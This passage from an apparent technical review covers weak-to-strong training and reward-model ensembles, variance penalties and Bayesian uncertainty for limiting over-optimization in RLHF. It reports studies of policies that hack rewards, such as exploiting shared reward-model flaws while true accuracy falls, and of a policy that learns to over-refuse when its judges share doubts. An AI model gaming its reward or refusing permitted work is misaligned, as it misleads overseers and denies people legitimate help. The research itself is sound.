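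- Filtering gave higher accuracy than ordinary training on weak labels in 14 of the 16, with one tie. The loss was on MMLU, where accuracy fell from 50.9% to 45.8% with Mistral-7B as the student.
- Reweighting gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 16. Its two losses were no larger than 0.2 percentage points.
- Filtering beat reweighting in ten of the 16, and reweighting won five.

Reweighting and filtering both used several responses per question, while ordinary training used one. When Guo and Yang cut the training set to the original size, reweighting did worse than ordinary training in three comparisons, once by 4.5 points. Filtering did worse in only one, by 1.2 points. So part of the benefit of reweighting may come from the extra responses.

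The source of the weights also matters. In Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong, weighting each label by its supervisor's confidence cut PGR by more than half. Researchers can at least check that confidence separately by seeing how consistently the supervisor answers repeated questions.

### Which disputed examples are worth keeping?

Some disputed examples may be more useful than others. Chan and colleagues try to identify the more useful ones by looking at similar examples. They train a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning instead of only the final answer. The reasoning answers biology questions, such as whether reducing the activity of one gene changes the activity of another.

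Six methods label each step as correct or incorrect, and the majority vote becomes the label. Three use the same language model, Qwen3-32B, with different background information. The other three have a smaller Qwen3 model continue the reasoning from that step several times and count how often it reaches the right final answer. All six use the true final answer, so the approach suits problems where people know the answer but cannot check the reasoning.

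Chan and colleagues then calculate two scores for each step:

- Self-consensus is 1 minus the variance of the six labels. It is 1 if all six agree, 0.86 if one dissents and 0.75 if they split evenly.
- Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps.

Neighbourhood consensus measures whether the labellers agreed about the neighbouring steps, but not whether those steps have the same label as the step being scored. A step labelled "correct" can score highly even when all its neighbours are labelled "incorrect".

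The steps fall into four groups, according to whether each of the two scores is high or low. The loss is the sum of M × CE(p, y) over the steps, where p is the student's score for a step, y is the majority label, and M is 1 for the groups the researcher keeps and 0 for the others. The researcher can then test the value of each group by changing which ones to keep.

The researchers tested the trained model by having it choose the best of eight answers from another language model, and they measured F1 on a type of cell that was not in the training data. Training on all the step labels gave an average F1 of 64.0%. Training on only the steps that scored high on both measures gave about the same F1 with 62% of the labels.

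Training only on disputed steps worked much worse, regardless of neighbourhood consensus. But adding disputed steps with high neighbourhood consensus to the steps that scored high on both measures improved results on the new cell type. Adding steps that scored low on both measures sometimes helped too. Chan and colleagues suggest that some of these low-scoring steps are hard rather than wrong.

They also use the groups to choose whole chains of reasoning, aiming for equal numbers of steps from all four. This limits the bias towards easy examples. With 100,000 of the 351,000 chains, F1 was about 64.5%, roughly the same as with all of them. On a separate task about genetic variants and disease, the smaller selections did better than the full set (88.9% and 89.1%, compared with 87.4%). With a different model writing the candidate answers, they did worse (68.4% and 69.7%, compared with 70.6%).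 The selection therefore reduces the amount of training data but does not reliably improve the student.

The experiment is also unusual for weak-to-strong training, because the student has 4 billion parameters and one of its supervisors has 32 billion.

### Letting the student label them

Once a student has learned from reliable labels, it may be able to label the questions that its supervisor could not. Shi and colleagues first train the strong model on the questions that the supervisor answers consistently. This student then answers each discarded question several times, and they keep those it answers consistently. Finally, they return to the original strong model and train it on both sets.

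The table gives the PGR for students of 70 billion (Llama 3) and 67 billion (DeepSeek) parameters, with supervisors of 8 and 7 billion.

| Models and dataset | All weak labels | Consistent labels only | With the student's labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 0.36 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

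A PGR above 1 means the student did better than one trained on ground truth. Most of the improvement came from dropping inconsistent labels, and relabelling added between 0.07 and 0.22. The last column shows the best result across several cut-offs, so it probably overstates what a researcher could achieve without ground truth to choose the cut-off.

Lang and colleagues let the student's answer override the supervisor's label from the start of training, but only on questions the student can probably answer correctly. To identify these questions, they add a classifier to the student and train it on science questions from another dataset, ARC, where they can check the student's answers. If the classifier estimates at least an 80% chance that the student can answer a new question correctly, the student's own answer becomes the label. The auxiliary confidence loss instead mixes the student's answer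 into every label.

The other questions keep their weak labels, with a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions:

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average label of similar questions

If the weak label is 0.3 and the average for similar questions is 0.8, the new label is 0.35. The adjustment moves a label by at most 0.1, and removing it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of the three test datasets.

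The student was Qwen-14B. The table shows PGR with two different supervisors on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

| Training method | GPT-2 supervisor | Qwen-1.8B supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 3.9% | 17.6% |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | −10.8% | 32.9% |
| Best other method tested | 5.5% | 40.1% |
| Selective method | 14.9% | 40.7% |

With the GPT-2 supervisor, the confidence loss made the student worse than its supervisor. The selective method raised PGR to 14.9%, from 3.9% with ordinary training, but this was a gain of only 2.8 points in accuracy. With the stronger supervisor, the selective method was almost level with the best alternative. On the other two datasets, it had the highest accuracy with both supervisors.

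The selective method depends on the classifier working on tasks other than the one it trained on. After training on ARC, the classifier predicted whether the student knew the answer with an AUROC of 0.89 on other science questions and 0.79 on BoolQ. On the harder arithmetic problems in GSM8K, its AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.69 when it trained on GSM8K itself. These results are a reason not to use the method on hard problems without anchors from the same task, although Lang and colleagues present them as encouraging. A classifier that cannot predict what the student knows would replace weak labels with the student's answers more or less at random.

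## What happens when disagreement among reward models lowers the reward?

The methods so far give the student a target answer. Essays and summaries have no short list of possible answers, so the supervisors score whatever the student writes. A researcher can then subtract a penalty from the score when the supervisors disagree. The penalty protects against one supervisor's mistakes, but not against a flaw that all of them reward, and it can steer the student away from good outputs.

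A reward model gives an output a single number for its quality. Developers usually train it on pairs of replies for which a person has chosen the better one. If r_1 and r_2 are the scores of the two replies, the predicted probability that a person prefers reply 1 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_1 − r_2))

A lead of 1 point therefore means a probability of 0.73. Developers then train a language model, the policy, to write outputs that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy corresponds to the student and the reward models to the supervisors.

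### How a policy over-optimizes

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n outputs and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy itself in many small steps. It usually includes a KL penalty, which subtracts β times the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point from the reward, to limit how far the policy drifts.

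Both methods favour outputs that the reward model overrates. Over-optimization occurs when the policy's score keeps rising while the true quality of its outputs falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this without human raters. It used the scores of a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained the other reward models on the gold model's preferences. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score in that experiment first rose with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then declined.

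### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for combining the scores R_i of k reward models:

- The mean is (1/k) Σ R_i.
- Worst-case optimization uses the minimum, min R_i.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where the researcher chooses λ.

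Suppose five reward models score two outputs, and λ is 0.5.

| Output | Scores | Variance | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The mean gives A and B the same reward, while the other two rules give A a higher reward. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 1, the mean leaves them equally likely, while the variance penalty makes A 2.7 times as likely as B.

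Unlike the variance of fixed labels, the variance among the reward models' scores depends on the policy's outputs, so the policy can increase its reward by producing outputs on which the reward models agree.

The rules also need scores on a common scale. The preference formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predictions. If one model's scores are all 10 points lower than the others', the minimum will nearly always come from that model. To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small training term that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

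### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. They trained the reward models on preferences between pairs of replies to 46,000 prompts, labeled by the gold model, which had 7 billion parameters. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning.

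With the 44-million-parameter models, best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 outputs gave a final gold score about 30% higher with an ensemble than with a single reward model. When the labels were noisy, the score was about 75% higher. Averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to over-optimization with noisy labels, but taking their minimum or penalizing their variance did not.

Over-optimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward or penalizing variance reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 to either rule stopped it. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

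The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model scored the final policy above one that used a single reward model. All the reward models were trained on noisy labels, and the disagreement penalty used λ = 0.5.

| Reward-model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

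Penalizing disagreement added 7 to 8 points with PPO (with standard deviations of 3 to 4 points) and 1.5 to 3.6 points with best-of-n sampling. Coste and colleagues found that, under PPO with noisy labels, the variance among the reward models grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized their mean reward but only 20% with the penalty. This suggests that a policy trained on the mean finds outputs that only some of the models overrate.

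Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether five reward models that share one pretrained base are different enough. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differ in pretraining seed with ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed.

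The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed much more about new outputs. When two of the largest models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they did not.

The table shows results for a dialogue assistant trained with PPO and the smallest reward models (220 million parameters). The scores come from a larger reward model that was not used in the training. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point. The penalty here is one standard deviation instead of a multiple of the variance.

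| β | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Fine-tuning seeds, penalty | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

Every policy got worse when β fell from 0.05 to 0.025, so no ensemble eliminated over-optimization. Using reward models with different pretraining seeds helped much more than penalizing disagreement did. The penalty raised the score of the more similar ensemble at a low β but lowered the score of the more varied one.

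Larger reward models reduced the problem but did not change how the methods ranked. In best-of-64 sampling on a summarization task, responses chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting policy on 85.3% of prompts. Averaging the rewards of an ensemble raised this to 87.3% when its members had different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% when they had different pretraining seeds. Taking the minimum reward instead of the mean gave 88.3% with different pretraining seeds.

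The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they found more over-optimization.

### Cheaper ensembles and Bayesian reward models

Pretraining five models is too expensive for most researchers. A cheaper ensemble uses one language model with several small output layers, or heads, each giving its own score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three heads on one model with three complete reward models and found similar gold scores under PPO. Each member can instead have its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a shared model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapters reduced reward hacking more than heads did. In all these ensembles, the members share a pretrained model,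 which is what limited the fine-tuning ensembles in 2023.

A Bayesian reward model can estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. It represents an output by a list of numbers z taken from a language model, and the score is a weighted sum of them. The uncertainty of the score is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

where H starts as a fixed multiple of the identity matrix and grows with the differences between the two replies in each training pair. Suppose there is only one feature and H starts at 1. If 99 training pairs differ by 1 in that feature, H is 100, and an output with z = 1 has an uncertainty of 0.1. If no pair differs in it, the uncertainty is 1. It also grows in proportion to z, so an output with ten times as much of a familiar feature is ten times as uncertain.

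*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this Bayesian method with ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters and dropout, which switches off random parts of a model to get several scores. The experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three preference datasets. The Bayesian method had the highest combined score for accuracy and confidence in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better on one dataset. Both methods worked much better when the underlying language model had already learned to judge preferences. According to *RewardUQ*, the choice and size of that model affected performance most. The paper does not test whether better uncertainty estimates produce a better policy.

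Other work uses the uncertainty during policy training. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains one model to output a distribution of scores and subtracts its uncertainty from the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) addresses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same prompt and rescales their rewards together, treating reliable and unreliable rewards alike. Both papers report that their methods reduce reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors. These results don't show whether several weaker supervisors work better than one model that estimates its own uncertainty.

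### How large should the penalty be?

Coste and colleagues chose λ by experiment and found that most reasonable values worked. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value from theory. They imagine an adversary who replaces the ensemble's scores with a less favourable distribution, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two. The worst outcome is

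R = −β ln[(1/k) Σ e^(−R_i/β)]

This formula approaches the mean of the scores as β grows, and their minimum as β shrinks towards zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are therefore versions of one formula, and the penalty's weight λ should be 1/(2β).

The variance penalty fails when the scores are far from normally distributed. Suppose four reward models give an output 1 point and the fifth gives it 11. The mean is 3 and the variance is 16, so with β = 1 the penalized score is 3 − 8 = −5, far below any model's score. The exact formula gives 1.22.

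Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as the default, because a small ensemble gives too little information about the rest of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71% with five models and normally distributed scores.

The theoretical value of λ also looks too large for the 2023 experiments. Coste and colleagues' main PPO runs with the variance penalty used β = 0.01, for which the theory gives λ = 50, but they set λ to 0.5. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and the KL penalty for simplicity, but acknowledge that the two can differ. They also suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for poorly calibrated variances. They report no experiments that could settle the question.

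Their derivation also shows that the penalty is a choice, because the same Bayesian calculation without the adversary has the opposite sign and raises the reward by the variance divided by 2β. Subtracting that term makes sense only if the researcher expects the policy to exploit the reward models' errors.

### Flaws that every reward model rewards

As with labels, disagreement does not reveal an error that all the supervisors share, so the variance penalty lets it through.

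Eisenstein and colleagues found five flaws of this kind, all in policies trained with the more varied ensembles:

- The dialogue assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% of the replies in the preference data.
- Summaries trained on human preferences became twice as long.
- The same summaries copied passages about twice as long from the source text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
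- Those summaries also left out more of the numbers in the source.

In each case, the individual reward models pushed the policy in the same direction as the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy that moves far enough from that data can reach outputs that all the reward models score wrongly in the same way. A variance penalty could make this worse, because it lowers the reward for outputs that exploit one model's error but not for outputs that exploit an error all the models share.

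Newer models show the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve arithmetic word problems. The reward was the average log-probability that four language models gave to "yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. The four came from different developers, although one was the model being trained. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

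An average of log-probabilities, like the logarithmic pool, falls sharply when one score is very low. One very low score should therefore have lowered the reward, so the evaluators probably came to accept the same wrong solutions. The experiment did not include a variance penalty.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when language-model judges share a mistaken doubt, the policy trained on their rewards becomes too cautious and learns to refuse. Combining the judges into a jury does not prevent this. Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own answers avoided the problem and worked as well as rewards based on an answer key.

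One option is to use a warning signal that does not depend on disagreement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes outputs whose internal features are unusual compared with those of outputs from the model before reinforcement learning. If the features represent such changes, the penalty could detect a sudden increase in lists or a doubling of length even when every reward model gives a high score.

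*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) instead uses disagreement to find unfamiliar outputs and retrains the reward model on them. This can repair errors that some ensemble members make, but the search would miss an output that every member overrates.

### Good outputs that the penalty rejects

Reward models can disagree about an unusual output because it is bad or because they have seen few like it. Suppose five models score an unusual answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its true quality is 3. All five correctly score an ordinary answer 2.2. The mean correctly ranks the unusual answer higher. The variance of its scores is 2, so subtracting λ times the variance from the mean ranks it below the ordinary answer whenever λ is above 0.4. Taking the minimum score also ranks it lower.

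*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes how lowering rewards too much, which it calls over-pessimism, leads training to exclude good policies. A KL penalty can have the same effect, because it discourages any large change to the policy, including an improvement. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the reward model to give cautious scores, then train the policy on those scores without a KL penalty.

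The reward models may also disagree because people do. If 60% of people prefer a blunt reply and 40% prefer a gentle one, a variance penalty can favour a bland third reply that nobody likes much. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains an ensemble so that the share of reward models preferring each reply matches the share of people who do. Ensembles of two to four models matched the human votes better than is possible for any single model that always picks one side, and the gains levelled off at about six models.
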